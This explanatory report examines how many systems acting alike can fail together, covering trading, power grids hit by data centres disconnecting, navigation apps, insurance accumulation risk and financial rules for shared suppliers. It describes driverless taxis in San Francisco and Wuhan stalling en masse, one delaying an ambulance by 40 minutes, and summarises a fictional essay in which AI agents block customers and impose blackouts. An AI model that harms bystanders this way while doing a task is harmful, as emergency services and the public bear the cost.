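Computers have long placed trading orders without a person approving each one. According to Anand and colleagues, algorithmic trading based on machine learning accounts for 60–70% of the value of share trading in the United States and other large markets. That is close to the figure often given for all algorithmic trading, much of which follows fixed rules, so the true figure for machine learning may be lower. Few of these systems are likely to be language models.

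AI agents with authority over investments are much rarer. According to The Brussels Times, Christine Lagarde, who heads the ECB and the ESRB, said that 5% of asset managers in a 2026 survey gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades. The proportion that let AI trade without approval is probably smaller, because the 5% includes managers whose AI only makes recommendations. Breeden says that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for less risky work such as research, although she thinks this could change quickly.

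There is less direct evidence for lending. The Bank of England's 2024 survey found that 55% of AI uses at British financial firms involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. These figures cover every use of AI, from fraud checks to customer service. Eastern Eye reports that firms are starting to use AI to assess borrowers and process insurance claims, though much of their AI still does routine work such as administration. A credit system can also approve routine applications by itself and send difficult ones to an employee.

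Human approval may not stop firms from reacting alike. If fifty fund managers receive the same recommendation to sell within the same minute, each may find it convincing, and none can see what the other forty-nine are about to do. Breeden doubts that people will be able to approve everything agents do. In shopping and payments, customers still usually make the final purchase themselves after an agent's recommendation, but technology companies and payment firms are working to automate that step too.

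## Electricity grids and road traffic

Grid operators cannot pause a city's electricity the way an exchange can pause trading during a crash, and a car that stops in a traffic lane blocks the vehicles behind it.

### Why devices that switch together strain a grid

A grid stores very little energy compared with what it delivers, so power stations have to produce almost exactly as much as customers use at every moment. The large generators on a grid turn in step, and their speed sets the frequency of the current, normally 60 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second) in North America. If customers suddenly switch on more equipment, the extra energy comes at first from the generators' motion, so they slow down and the frequency falls. Switching equipment off speeds them up and raises the frequency. Automatic controls adjust the power stations' output within seconds. If the frequency still falls too far,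 relays disconnect some customers to keep the rest of the grid running.

The first movement of the frequency depends on how much energy the spinning machines hold:

change in Hz per second = imbalance × normal frequency / (2 × stored energy)

If customers switch on 700 megawatts of equipment at once on a large grid whose machines store 600,000 megawatt-seconds of energy, the frequency starts falling at 0.035 Hz per second, which leaves the controls plenty of time to respond. On an island grid that stores 30,000 megawatt-seconds, it starts falling at 0.7 Hz per second and would reach 59 Hz in about a second and a half.

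Enough small devices can together produce a step of this size. Suppose 100,000 electric-car chargers of 7 kilowatts each run for 2.4 hours a day. If their owners plug in at random times, about 10,000 chargers are running at any moment and use 70 MW, and the total rarely differs from that by more than 2 MW. If every charger is instead set to start on the same price signal, such as a cheap rate that begins at midnight, all 100,000 start together and add 700 MW at once. Each household uses as much energy as before and pays less for it, so no customer has a reason to object.

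The gap between random and simultaneous switching widens as the number of devices grows. With a hundred times as many chargers, the midnight step would be a hundred times as large, but the random variation would grow only tenfold. A price that changes every few minutes could also make the chargers repeatedly switch on and off together. If they all start when power is cheap, the surge raises the price, they all stop, and the price falls again.

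Ordinary schedules already have a milder effect of this kind, without any AI involved. In continental Europe, many power stations change their output on the hour, when one set of contracts ends and the next begins, which makes the grid's frequency wobble regularly. On the evening of 10 January 2019, one of these wobbles coincided with a measurement error on lines between Germany and Austria, and the frequency dropped from 50 Hz to about 49.8 Hz.

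Researchers have simulated what could happen if somebody switched many household devices on or off at once. In 2018 Saleh Soltan, Prateek Mittal and Vincent Poor of Princeton University modelled hackers controlling air conditioners and heaters over the internet. In their simulation of Poland's grid at its summer peak, a sudden 1% increase in demand caused a cascade of line failures that left 86% of demand without supply. A year later Bing Huang, Alvaro Cardenas and Ross Baldick ran similar attacks on a model of a large North American grid that represented protective equipment in more detail. The attacks could split the grid into parts and force it to disconnect some customers, but the protection prevented a complete blackout in a wide variety of cases. The effect on the grid would be the same if a price signal or an AI system, rather than a hacker, switched the devices.

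### What AI controls in a grid

AI has a limited role in running grids today. Grid companies mostly use machine learning to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms. Control-room staff act on the forecasts with the help of conventional optimisation software, and the relays that respond within a fraction of a second follow fixed settings. Automation goes further with equipment that customers and investors own. Tesla's Autobidder, for example, uses machine-learning forecasts to decide when large batteries buy and sell power, and some electricity suppliers schedule their customers' car chargers automatically.

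In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) imagine a grid in which AI agents have a much larger role. In this scenario, agents that trade electricity might follow one another and make prices swing, or settle on high prices without agreeing to do so. Unlike a swing in a bond's price, a swing in electricity trading can also affect how much power flows. Darius and colleagues describe their method as exploratory, say that research on such risks is only beginning, and give no field data on how likely these failures are.

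### Data centres that left the grid together

The best-documented case of large electricity users acting simultaneously happened on 10 July 2024. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's grids, investigated it in *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. The review gives the location only as the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that serves the eastern half of the continent. PJM, which operates part of that grid, places the event in the zone of Dominion Energy, the main utility in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres.

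At about 7 p.m. a device that protects a high-voltage line against lightning failed and caused a short circuit. Equipment at both ends of the line switched it off, then automatically tried several times to switch it on again. Each attempt failed because the short circuit was permanent, causing six faults in 82 seconds. The grid's protection cleared all six correctly, and none lasted longer than 0.066 seconds, but during each fault the voltage in the area fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

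Data centres protect their computers and cooling from such dips by switching to batteries or flywheels, and then to diesel generators if the dip lasts. Many return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. But some data centres in this event also had a rule that NERC (2025) calls "3 strikes you're out". If three dips occurred within a minute, the data centre switched to its own power and stayed on it until somebody reconnected it by hand.

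The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand then left the grid and stayed off for hours. In all, the data centres dropped about 1,500 MW, more than twice the step in the charger example and in the opposite direction. The frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. The voltage reached 7% above normal, and operators had to switch off equipment to lower it. NERC concluded that neither rise was dangerous, but grid operators had not expected the loss. They have traditionally planned for the sudden failure of a large power station, not the sudden loss of such a large group of customers. They would face a further problem if such customers all reconnected at once.

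The line's equipment and the data centres' counting rule both worked as intended. The harm came from their combination, and from many data centres disconnecting after the same number of dips. According to the times in NERC's review, no 60-second period contained more than four dips, so a data centre that waited for five would have stayed connected. Different thresholds would have spread out the disconnections or prevented some of them. But each owner was protecting its own machines and had little reason to consider the other owners' settings.

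The switches followed fixed settings, so no AI system made any of these decisions. Some of the computers may have been running AI models, but the switches would have acted the same way whatever the computers were doing. NERC (2026) has since published a review of cryptocurrency mines, which also reduce their demand when the voltage dips. AI matters here mainly because it is one of the reasons for building more data centres, which increases the amount of demand that can disappear at once.

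### A larger event in two waves

On 22 July 2026 the same area lost about 3,800 MW of demand, in the largest event of this kind PJM has experienced. According to Dominion's preliminary findings, reported by PJM, a mechanical failure took a line out of service at 7:56 a.m., and data centres using 2,970 MW switched to their own power. The sudden drop in demand pushed up the voltage, which caused a second group of data centres, using 1,099 MW, to leave the grid as well.

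The first disconnections had a common cause, the dip in voltage, and the second wave was a cascade. Demand across PJM's territory fell by almost 4%, from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW. Operators restored the balance within nine minutes, and the standards allow 30. Bob Marshall, whose company Ting Labs monitors voltage with 1.4 million sensors, said the disturbance extended as far as Chicago (McLaughlin, 2026, *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid*).

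Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said that the data centres were disconnecting too early. He compared them to wind and solar farms, many of which once had settings that disconnected them during minor disturbances. German rules made such settings uniform by requiring small solar systems to switch off when the grid frequency reached 50.2 Hz, slightly above the normal 50 Hz. By the time the government ordered owners to change the setting in 2012, hundreds of thousands of systems could have switched off at the same moment.

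NERC had warned the industry about data centres before the larger event. On 4 May 2026 it issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind and only the third in its history, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). The alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), lists seven actions for grid companies, including simulating how data centres respond to faults, installing recorders that capture what happens during faults and, where possible, testing new sites at voltages 10% above and below normal. After an earlier alert, NERC had found that most companies lacked adequate procedures for such customers.

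Companies had to report their progress by 3 August but did not have to take the actions. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says the matter is urgent because demand can vanish within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond. Six days before the July event, the federal energy regulator ordered NERC to write enforceable standards. PJM expects the rules on staying connected during a dip to follow in 2027.

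### Dark traffic signals in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo runs driverless taxis in the city. Its cars all use the same AI driver, so they follow the same procedure at a dark signal. They treat it as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns to cross. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote employee and waits for a reply before crossing.

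Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes these checks as a precaution from the company's early days that had worked in smaller outages. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. In a filing to California's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and had few problems in the first hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above their usual level, and employees took longer to answer. Some cars stood at junctions waiting for answers. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 p.m.

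A small increase in requests can cause long delays if it pushes the total above what the staff can handle. Suppose employees can answer 40 requests a minute. If the cars send 35, most get an answer quickly, but if they send 45, the backlog grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and a new request takes almost four minutes. Waymo's real figures are not public. At a hearing in March 2026, its representatives declined to tell the city how many remote employees it had for each car, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA).

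Stopped cars can also create more work for the remote staff. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so somebody might have to free a particular car before the ones behind it could move. This is difficult if the company's system handles each car separately. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reported that the power cut also affected mobile phone networks, which could have made it harder for cars to contact the staff. In its filing, Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests and does not mention lost connections.

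The cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area during those eleven hours. Waymo points out that this total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of the stops, and people had to retrieve them after the rest. Only 829 cars were there, so some must have stopped more than once, and SFCTA confuses stops with cars when it says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled.

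Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of driverless cars, called the episode an operational management failure rather than a fault in the cars' software, according to Fortune (2025). The cars shared one AI system, and its caution produced the requests, but there were too few people to answer them. A human check that works well when one car requests it can fail when hundreds of identical cars do so on the same evening.

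Waymo has since set up an internal alarm for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark part of a city as being without power, so that cars have the reason for the dark signals and need less help. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, said that cars with this information do not need to contact remote staff at dark signals at all (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). This removes the bottleneck, but all the cars lose the staff's second opinion at the same time. If unaided cars misjudged one dark junction in a thousand, they would make about seven mistakes in 7,000 crossings.

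### From the substation to the ambulance

The failure in San Francisco cascaded from the electricity grid to road traffic. The fire cut the power, which darkened the traffic signals and led cars to stop, and some of the stopped cars held up emergency services. The power cut made the signals fail together. So many cars needed help at the same time because they all followed the same procedure.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed with the state, reports that a stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and another blocked a fire engine on its way to an active fire. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services and spent over two and a half hours on them, mostly on hold. One employee stayed on the line for 53 minutes. In at least seven incidents, a stopped car blocked buses or trams, one of which was 41 minutes late.

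The fire crew that reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. had to move a Waymo out of the way before other crews could get in. If the substation's failure had caused the car to stop, the car then interfered with the substation's repair. But nobody has explained why the car had stopped, and the crew arrived almost three hours before the surge in requests for help.

The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo suspended its service, because a suspension stops new trips but does not remove the cars already on the streets. The transport agency believes its staff recorded only some of the incidents because they were busy with the emergency. It also warns that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut. Emergency calls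 were about 40% above average that day, and the large majority were unrelated to driverless cars.

None of the organisations that suffered these delays had chosen to use Waymo's software, so they could not have protected themselves by buying a different system, as a bank can when its own model proves unreliable. The delays were an externality, like the harm to rejected loan applicants in the two-firm game.

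### Other fleets that stopped

On 31 March 2026, more than 100 Apollo Go driverless taxis, operated by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on the roads of Wuhan in central China. Police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m. (Caixin Global, 2026). Some cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, and passengers were afraid to get out because traffic was passing on both sides (Los Angeles Times, *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan*, 2026). Police reported no injuries, although videos appeared to show other vehicles hitting some of the stopped taxis (Wang, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, 2026).

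So many cars stopped at once that they almost certainly had a fault in common. Baidu had hundreds of taxis in Wuhan, and if 500 cars each broke down independently once every hundred days, about five would stop on a typical day. The police reported only a "system malfunction", and Baidu gave no details. Analysts cited by TechNode (2026) suggested that a fault in the connection to Baidu's cloud computers, or in the driving software, had triggered a "safe stop". Stopping is sensible for one car that has lost its connection, but a hundred cars stopping at once block the roads, and staff cannot reach all the passengers who need rescuing.

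The Wuhan failure also affected companies that were not involved. China suspended new licences for driverless taxis and stopped all operators from expanding their fleets, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). Shares in Baidu fell by 3.9%, and its rivals' shares fell by less.

Waymo's cars all share a weakness in handling flooded roads, but it does not stop them all at once. In May 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after some had driven onto flooded roads in Texas. It issued a software update, but a car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta (Engadget, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded streets*, 2026). By 25 May the company had suspended service in six cities (Semafor, *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding*, 2026). On 18 November its cars blocked flooded streets in San Francisco,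 and it suspended service across the Bay Area (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*).

A single update can repair every car in a fleet, but an incomplete repair leaves them all with the same weakness, which appears wherever heavy rain falls next. Suspending the service limits the danger by taking all the cars off the road in an orderly way. Waymo paused its Bay Area service on 23 November, before a storm arrived (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*, 2026). Everyone who relies on the service loses it on the same day, but its cars do not block ambulances.

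Each of these fleets belongs to one operator, so they are narrower examples than a model that serves thousands of firms. However, Waymo began carrying Uber's customers in Austin and Atlanta in 2025, so a suspension there can interrupt both companies' business.

### How navigation apps can move a jam

Human drivers can also act alike if they take the same advice. Suppose 2,000 drivers an hour can choose between a main road and a back road. The main road takes 20 + m/100 minutes when m cars an hour use it. The back road is shorter but narrower, so it takes 10 + b/50 minutes when b cars an hour use it.

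| Drivers on the main road | Drivers on the back road | Main road | Back road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0 | 40 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 1,500 | 500 | 35 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 0 | 2,000 | 20 minutes | 50 minutes |

If everyone is on the main road, an app that uses current travel times recommends the back road, where the trip would take 10 minutes. If a quarter of the drivers follow the advice, everyone saves time. If all the drivers follow it, the jam moves to the back road and the trip takes 50 minutes, longer than before. At its next update, the app would send everyone back to the main road. The chargers that respond to one price have the same problem, because each charger or driver responds to conditions that the others are about to change.

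A good app avoids these swings by updating often and predicting how traffic will develop, which companies such as Google do with machine learning. It can then guide drivers towards the even split, where each road takes 30 minutes and no driver would save time by switching. The average trip would be 25 seconds shorter if about 1,170 drivers used the main road and 830 the back road, but those on the main road would take five minutes longer than the others and would want to switch.

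The loss can be much greater in a real network. In 2008 Hyejin Youn, Michael Gastner and Hawoong Jeong simulated the roads of Boston, London and New York. They compared drivers who each take their own fastest route with drivers who follow the routes that minimise everyone's total travel time. At some levels of traffic, the selfish routes in Boston took 30% longer. This figure estimates the room for improvement that remains even if an app gives every driver accurate information. It does not measure harm from apps, since drivers without apps also look for the fastest route and are worse at finding it.

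Navigation apps can also treat a road as a good route when it is empty because of danger. During the wildfires of December 2017, police in Los Angeles asked drivers to avoid the apps, which were directing some of them onto quiet roads in neighbourhoods near the fires. In these cases many people were using the same software, and some of that software uses machine learning, but the basic problem would be the same if they were all following a traffic report on the radio.

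### A fictional disaster and its precedents

*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, a 2025 essay, opens with a fictional disaster in July 2028 that kills hundreds of people. A bug at an internet company takes down many services. Their AI agents rent servers from other cloud companies, whose own agents mistake the rush for an attack and block customers. Some firms switch to servers on their own premises, and AI agents at power companies respond to the extra demand for electricity by imposing blackouts. Driverless cars pull over and trap ambulances, while small investors' agents disrupt the stock market.

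Several of these events have precedents, but few of the precedents involve AI.

| Link in the story | Closest precedent | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|
| A bug at one company disrupts many others | Internet outages of October and November 2025 | Ordinary software faults |
| Customers who switch overload other providers | None confirmed | None |
| Automatic defences block real customers | OpenAI's supplier, July 2026 | Ordinary network defences |
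| Moving computing work causes blackouts | None; Virginia's data centres left the grid | Ordinary protection settings |
| Driverless cars stop and delay ambulances | San Francisco, December 2025 | One shared AI driver |
| Trading programs upset the market | Flash crash, May 2010 | Programs with fixed rules |

The link through the electricity supply is the weakest. When work moves from a failed cloud company to other computers, demand falls in one place as it rises in another, so the total might not change much. The Virginia events left the grid with too little demand, while the story involves too much. The closest real concern is large customers reconnecting all at once, which NERC has warned about. Today, people order rolling blackouts as a last resort, so the story also depends on power companies handing that decision to agents.

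The incidents in San Francisco and Wuhan are strong precedents for cars stopping together, but they involved hundreds of cars at most, compared with millions in the story. The San Francisco incident also began with a power cut, whereas in the story a computing failure leads to the power cut.

The essay presents the story as fiction and says experts will probably dispute its details. It argues that agents of many different kinds, each doing what its owner wants, could combine in ways that nobody foresees. Most of the story is therefore a cascade between different kinds of systems, so giving each company a different AI model would do little to prevent it. Shared systems matter at only two points: the internet company that everyone depends on and the cars that all pull over.

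A scenario with many steps is less likely than any one of them. If the first bug has happened and each of the five later steps has a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has only about a 3% chance of happening (0.5⁵). But a large failure could spread by many other routes. With twenty independent chains that each had a 3% chance, at least one would be completed almost half the time. Nobody has measured the chance of any of these steps, so a single real case such as San Francisco is more informative than the number of steps in the scenario.

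## What insurers and public authorities can do

A firm that chooses a different AI model from its rivals makes joint failure less harmful, but most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose ten payment companies can each use model A or model B, and each model has a 1% chance per year of failing for a day. Nine companies have chosen A. If the tenth does too, nobody can make a payment on the day A fails, which costs the public £100 million. If it chooses B, one company stays open that day and the cost falls to £80 million. The £20 million saving is worth £200,000 a year to the public on average. B's failures do little harm, because customers can turn to the other nine companies.

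The tenth company receives only a small part of the benefit of choosing B. It might earn an extra £1 million in fees on the day A fails, or £10,000 a year on average. If connecting to B costs £20,000 a year more than connecting to A, the company will choose A. The added risk from choosing the same system as everyone else is an externality, meaning that it falls largely on others, so firms take too few precautions even when every manager is careful. An insurer or a public authority could make the safer choice worthwhile by charging companies more for using A or by requiring some variety in the systems they use.

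### Why a shared model worries insurers

Correlated failures expose insurers to accumulation risk, the risk that one event produces claims from many customers at once. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies that each pay £100,000 if the customer's AI system fails badly, and each customer has a 1% chance of such a failure each year.

| | Independent failures | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims a year | 10 | 10 |
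| Claims in a typical year | 7 to 13 | None |
| Claims in the worst year of a hundred | About 18 | 1,000 |
| Money needed to pay claims | £2 million | £100 million |
| Premium for each policy | About £1,070 | About £8,330 |

If failures are independent, £2 million covers the insurer's claims in more than 99.8% of years, but if the firms share a model, the insurer needs £100 million for the year when that model fails. The premiums assume that investors want an 8% annual return on the money the insurer must hold beyond its premiums, and they exclude office costs. Few firms would pay £8,330 a year for a 1% chance of receiving £100,000.

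Selling more policies reduces the money an insurer needs per policy only if customers' failures are independent. In that case, growing from 1,000 to 10,000 customers would cut the amount from £2,000 to about £1,300. If all the customers use the same model, the insurer would still need £100,000 per policy, because they could all claim at once. The insurer could instead limit how many users of each model it insures. If 250 customers use each of four unrelated models, the worst single event costs £25 million. Charging users of the most popular model a higher premium would also give firms a reason to choose another one.

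To do this, an insurer has to know which models its customers use and how much they depend on them. In *AI Catastrophe Risk*, Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum of CyberCube, which sells risk analysis to insurers, explain that a scan from outside can show that a company uses Claude but cannot easily show what for. Questionnaires help, but the answers soon go out of date.

One framework sorts AI losses into six families of events. The first is legal disputes over a model's design, such as its use of copyrighted books. In the second, a person acts on bad information from an AI system, and in the third, the system itself makes the bad decision. The other three are physical harm, attacks that use or target AI, and supply chain failures. Supply chain failures include outages and withdrawn models, and could affect every user of a model at once. Insurers can use the framework to check which policies might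 have to pay, but it does not estimate the size or probability of any loss.

Insuring customers in different regions offers little protection against the failure of a shared AI model. A hurricane damages one region, so an insurer can balance its customers there with customers elsewhere. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re warns that a flaw in a widely used model could cause losses in many industries and countries at once, and that such losses are difficult to model with existing methods (Bolivar, *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*).

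### Exclusions, new policies and limits

Some insurers have responded by refusing to cover the risk. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a report for the Geneva Association, an insurers' association, says that many cyber and professional liability policies are starting to exclude generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026. Many other policies do not mention AI at all, so neither the insurer nor the customer can be sure what they cover until somebody makes a claim.

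Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re bases its price on a model's measured error rate and pays for financial losses when the model fails, whether or not anyone sues. Armilla, whose policies are backed by insurers in the Lloyd's market, covers legal costs and damages when a model underperforms. The Chinese insurer PICC is testing a policy for generated content that infringes copyright or damages someone's reputation. AXA XL has extended its cyber policies to cover contaminated training data and some breaches of EU AI law, but mainly for companies that develop their own models. Jia and colleagues point out that this extension may not help a firm that uses a service such as ChatGPT, which is how most firms come to share a model.

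Limits on total exposure are more developed in cyber insurance. In 2021 Chubb introduced policy wording that lets it set separate limits for events that affect many customers at once. Such limits keep the insurer solvent, but they leave customers with more of the loss. After the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, Parametrix estimated that insurance would cover only 10–20% of the largest American companies' losses, because their policies had low limits and high deductibles.

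Demand for AI cover appears strong. Jia and colleagues report a survey of 600 people who influence insurance purchases at companies in six countries. More than 90% saw a need for cover, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. These answers may overstate demand, because respondents did not have to buy anything and the association behind the survey has members who would like to sell such policies. The firms with the greatest exposure and the worst past failures were the most interested, so a price based on the average firm would be too low to cover their risk.

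Insurance can also make customers less careful, since the insurer pays for part of the damage. Jia and colleagues suggest that insurers make cover conditional on audits, certificates and reports of failures. A firm in an adoption race would then have to show that its agent works before insuring it. But if every insurer accepted the same certificate, firms might all buy the system that already had it.

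Governments can cover the part of a loss that is too large for insurers. Britain did this for terrorism in 1993, after bombings in London led insurers to withdraw cover. Insurers pool the risk in a company called Pool Re, and the Treasury lends it money if its funds run out. A similar scheme for AI could make cover affordable, but unless it charged more to cover popular models, it would also encourage firms to use the same ones by reducing their losses when they fail together. Banks have a similar incentive to make identical investments when they expect to be rescued together.

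### A simulated insurance market

*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a simulation to test whether insurance would make firms more willing to adopt AI. The 300 simulated firms could buy AI services from four vendors. In half of the runs, they could also buy insurance from four private insurers or a fund of last resort. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, decided for each firm whether to adopt AI, which vendor to use and whether to buy insurance.

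The losses came from an experiment with a working agent, which carried out 68,058 office tasks such as cleaning up files and updating records. A program checked the results for damage and assigned it a monetary value. Yuan and colleagues then ran the 300-day simulation three times with insurance and three times without, with the same firms and the same evidence of agents' mistakes in each pair of runs.

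By the end of the runs, 84% of firms used AI when insurance was available, compared with 75% when it was not. Four firms went bankrupt across the three insured runs, compared with 13 in the uninsured runs. Insurance payments reached firms before they ran out of cash, so more firms survived to benefit from AI. The insurers remained profitable, collecting $7.8 million in premiums and paying $4.7 million in claims.

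Part of insurance's effect on adoption is built into the program. A firm adopts AI only if the language model scores the idea highly enough, and the required score falls as neighbouring firms adopt. Without insurance, the program counts the neighbours' adoption as a fifth lower than it is. With insurance, the reduction is smaller, so firms would adopt more readily even if no insurer paid a claim.

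The results also depend on how the simulated managers make decisions. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the language model with fixed rules, an average of 4.67 firms went bankrupt even with insurance available, slightly more than the 4.33 that failed without insurance when the language model made the decisions. In the main runs, all 300 managers were copies of one model, so their decisions may have been more alike than those of real managers. The effect of insurance kept the same direction when the researchers varied seven of their assumptions, but they tested this with only one of the three sets of random events.

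The simulation by Yuan and colleagues leaves out the event that matters most for accumulation risk, a fault that affects every customer of one vendor at once. They acknowledge this and propose it as a future test. Claims used up about 60% of premiums, so a shared fault that raised claims by two-thirds would have used up the rest. The simulated insurers also paid valid claims immediately, whereas a small firm could run out of cash before a real dispute over who caused an AI failure was settled.

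In the simulation, insurance lengthened the average vendor contract from about 170 days to 198. If more firms use AI under longer contracts, more firms could be exposed to the same vendor's next fault. The simulation therefore shows how insurance might support adoption, but gives little reason to expect insurance to make joint failures rarer.

### Rules for shared suppliers in finance

Financial authorities have gone furthest in supervising the suppliers that many firms share. In 2024 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, identified dependence on a few suppliers and correlated markets as risks of AI (Mondo Visione, *FSB Assesses The Financial Stability Implications Of Artificial Intelligence*). In August 2026 its chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, warned that reliance on a handful of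 powerful technology companies could undermine confidence in the whole system (Seers, 2026, *AI cyber risk now top concern for global financial system, warns FSB*).

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts, plan how they would leave an important supplier, and consider whether a new contract would make them too dependent on one company. These duties cover AI services too. The registers help the authorities identify suppliers whose failure would affect much of the financial system, and the authorities can designate those suppliers as critical.

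The first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, named 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell access to foundation models, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A bank's supplier is therefore supervised if the bank buys a Claude model through Amazon, but not if it buys the same model directly from Anthropic.

A company on the list has to answer the authorities' questions, admit inspectors and respond to recommendations. If it refuses to cooperate, they can fine it up to 1% of its average daily turnover for each day of refusal, for up to six months, which comes to at most about 0.5% of a year's turnover. The authorities cannot fine a company for rejecting a recommendation, but as a last resort national supervisors can order banks to stop using its service. No authority could use these powers until the first list appeared, so there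 is little experience to judge them by.

Britain has a similar regime for critical third parties, under rules in force since January 2025. The Treasury designates a supplier if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The supplier must then map the resources behind its services, test how it would cope with severe disruption, and report serious incidents to regulators and customers. Regulators can investigate it, censure it publicly and restrict its sales to financial firms.

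In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any companies in the year since the rules took effect, so the regime did not yet cover any AI provider. The committee urged the government to designate the AI and cloud companies that the financial sector depends on.

On 10 June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published a draft of 12 practices for financial firms, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. They cover directors' duties, the management of AI systems from development to use, and risks from cyberattacks and outside suppliers. In a press release, the FSB (2026) said it did not intend to set an international standard or to address newly emerged risks from the most advanced models. The practices have no legal force and place no obligations on AI providers. The law firm Skadden nevertheless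 expects supervisors to draw on them, in *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026).

The final version, published in October, is stricter about agents. According to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), the FSB asks firms to decide when an agent must get a person's approval, based on the risks of each use. The FSB also dropped its earlier advice to treat AI systems as "synthetic employees", because agents do not reason as people do and may interpret a goal in unexpected ways. An approval rule can stop one bank's agent from making a bad trade, but people at many banks may still approve the same sale at once.

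### Tests, liability and reporting

In the two-firm game that leads to early adoption, each firm deploys an unreliable agent because it would lose customers if it waited alone. A rule that bars each firm from deploying its agent until the agent passes a test removes that risk, because the rival has to wait too. The rule has to apply to every serious competitor, or the firms it covers will lose business to exempt rivals.

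Testing for rare mistakes takes many trials. If an agent makes a serious mistake once in every 1,000 tasks, it has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 independent tasks without one (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). So 3,000 clean trials are good evidence that the true rate is lower than 1 in 1,000, but 100 would be very weak evidence of that. The results apply only to tasks like those in the test.

The EU's AI Act sets specific requirements for high-risk systems, including some financial uses, as Funcas' *La IA entra en la agenda de la estabilidad financiera* (2026) notes. Once these requirements apply, a developer of software that assesses whether people can repay a loan will have to test it and design it so that a person can oversee it. But each developer tests its own product, so the tests do not show whether ten approved products make the same mistakes. A supervisor could find out by running all ten on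 the same cases and comparing the errors.

Supervisors can also check whether firms would react to a shock in the same way. In an exercise that ended in 2024, the Bank of England asked about 50 financial firms how they would respond to the same severe market shock. It combined their answers to work out the effect on the market, then asked the firms how they would react to that. No firm could have run this test alone, because it would not have known its rivals' plans. The Treasury Committee has called for AI-specific stress tests.

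Liability makes firms pay for the harm their agents do. Laux and colleagues describe a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot promised a refund that did not exist. Full liability would even help with shared outages. If the ten payment companies all used model A and had to compensate the public for the £100 million loss, each would owe £10 million, or £100,000 a year on average. That is half the harm that the tenth company adds by choosing A, but it is enough to make B worth an extra £20,000.

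In practice, much of this harm goes uncompensated. Bolivar reports that contracts frequently limit what AI vendors owe their customers. New EU rules for products sold after 9 December 2026 treat software as a product, but they compensate individuals for harm such as injury and property damage, not businesses for lost income. A small vendor may also be unable to pay. If it has £5 million and a 1% chance each year of causing £100 million of damage, it would lose £50,000 a year on average, while the average harm would be £1 million a year. Compulsory insurance would solve this problem if insurers were willing to provide it.

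The legal test for negligence can also encourage uniformity. Courts may judge whether a firm was careful by looking at what other firms did, so using the same model as everyone else is a useful defence. But courts do not have to accept this defence. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for cargo lost in a storm because the boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tugs carried radios at the time.

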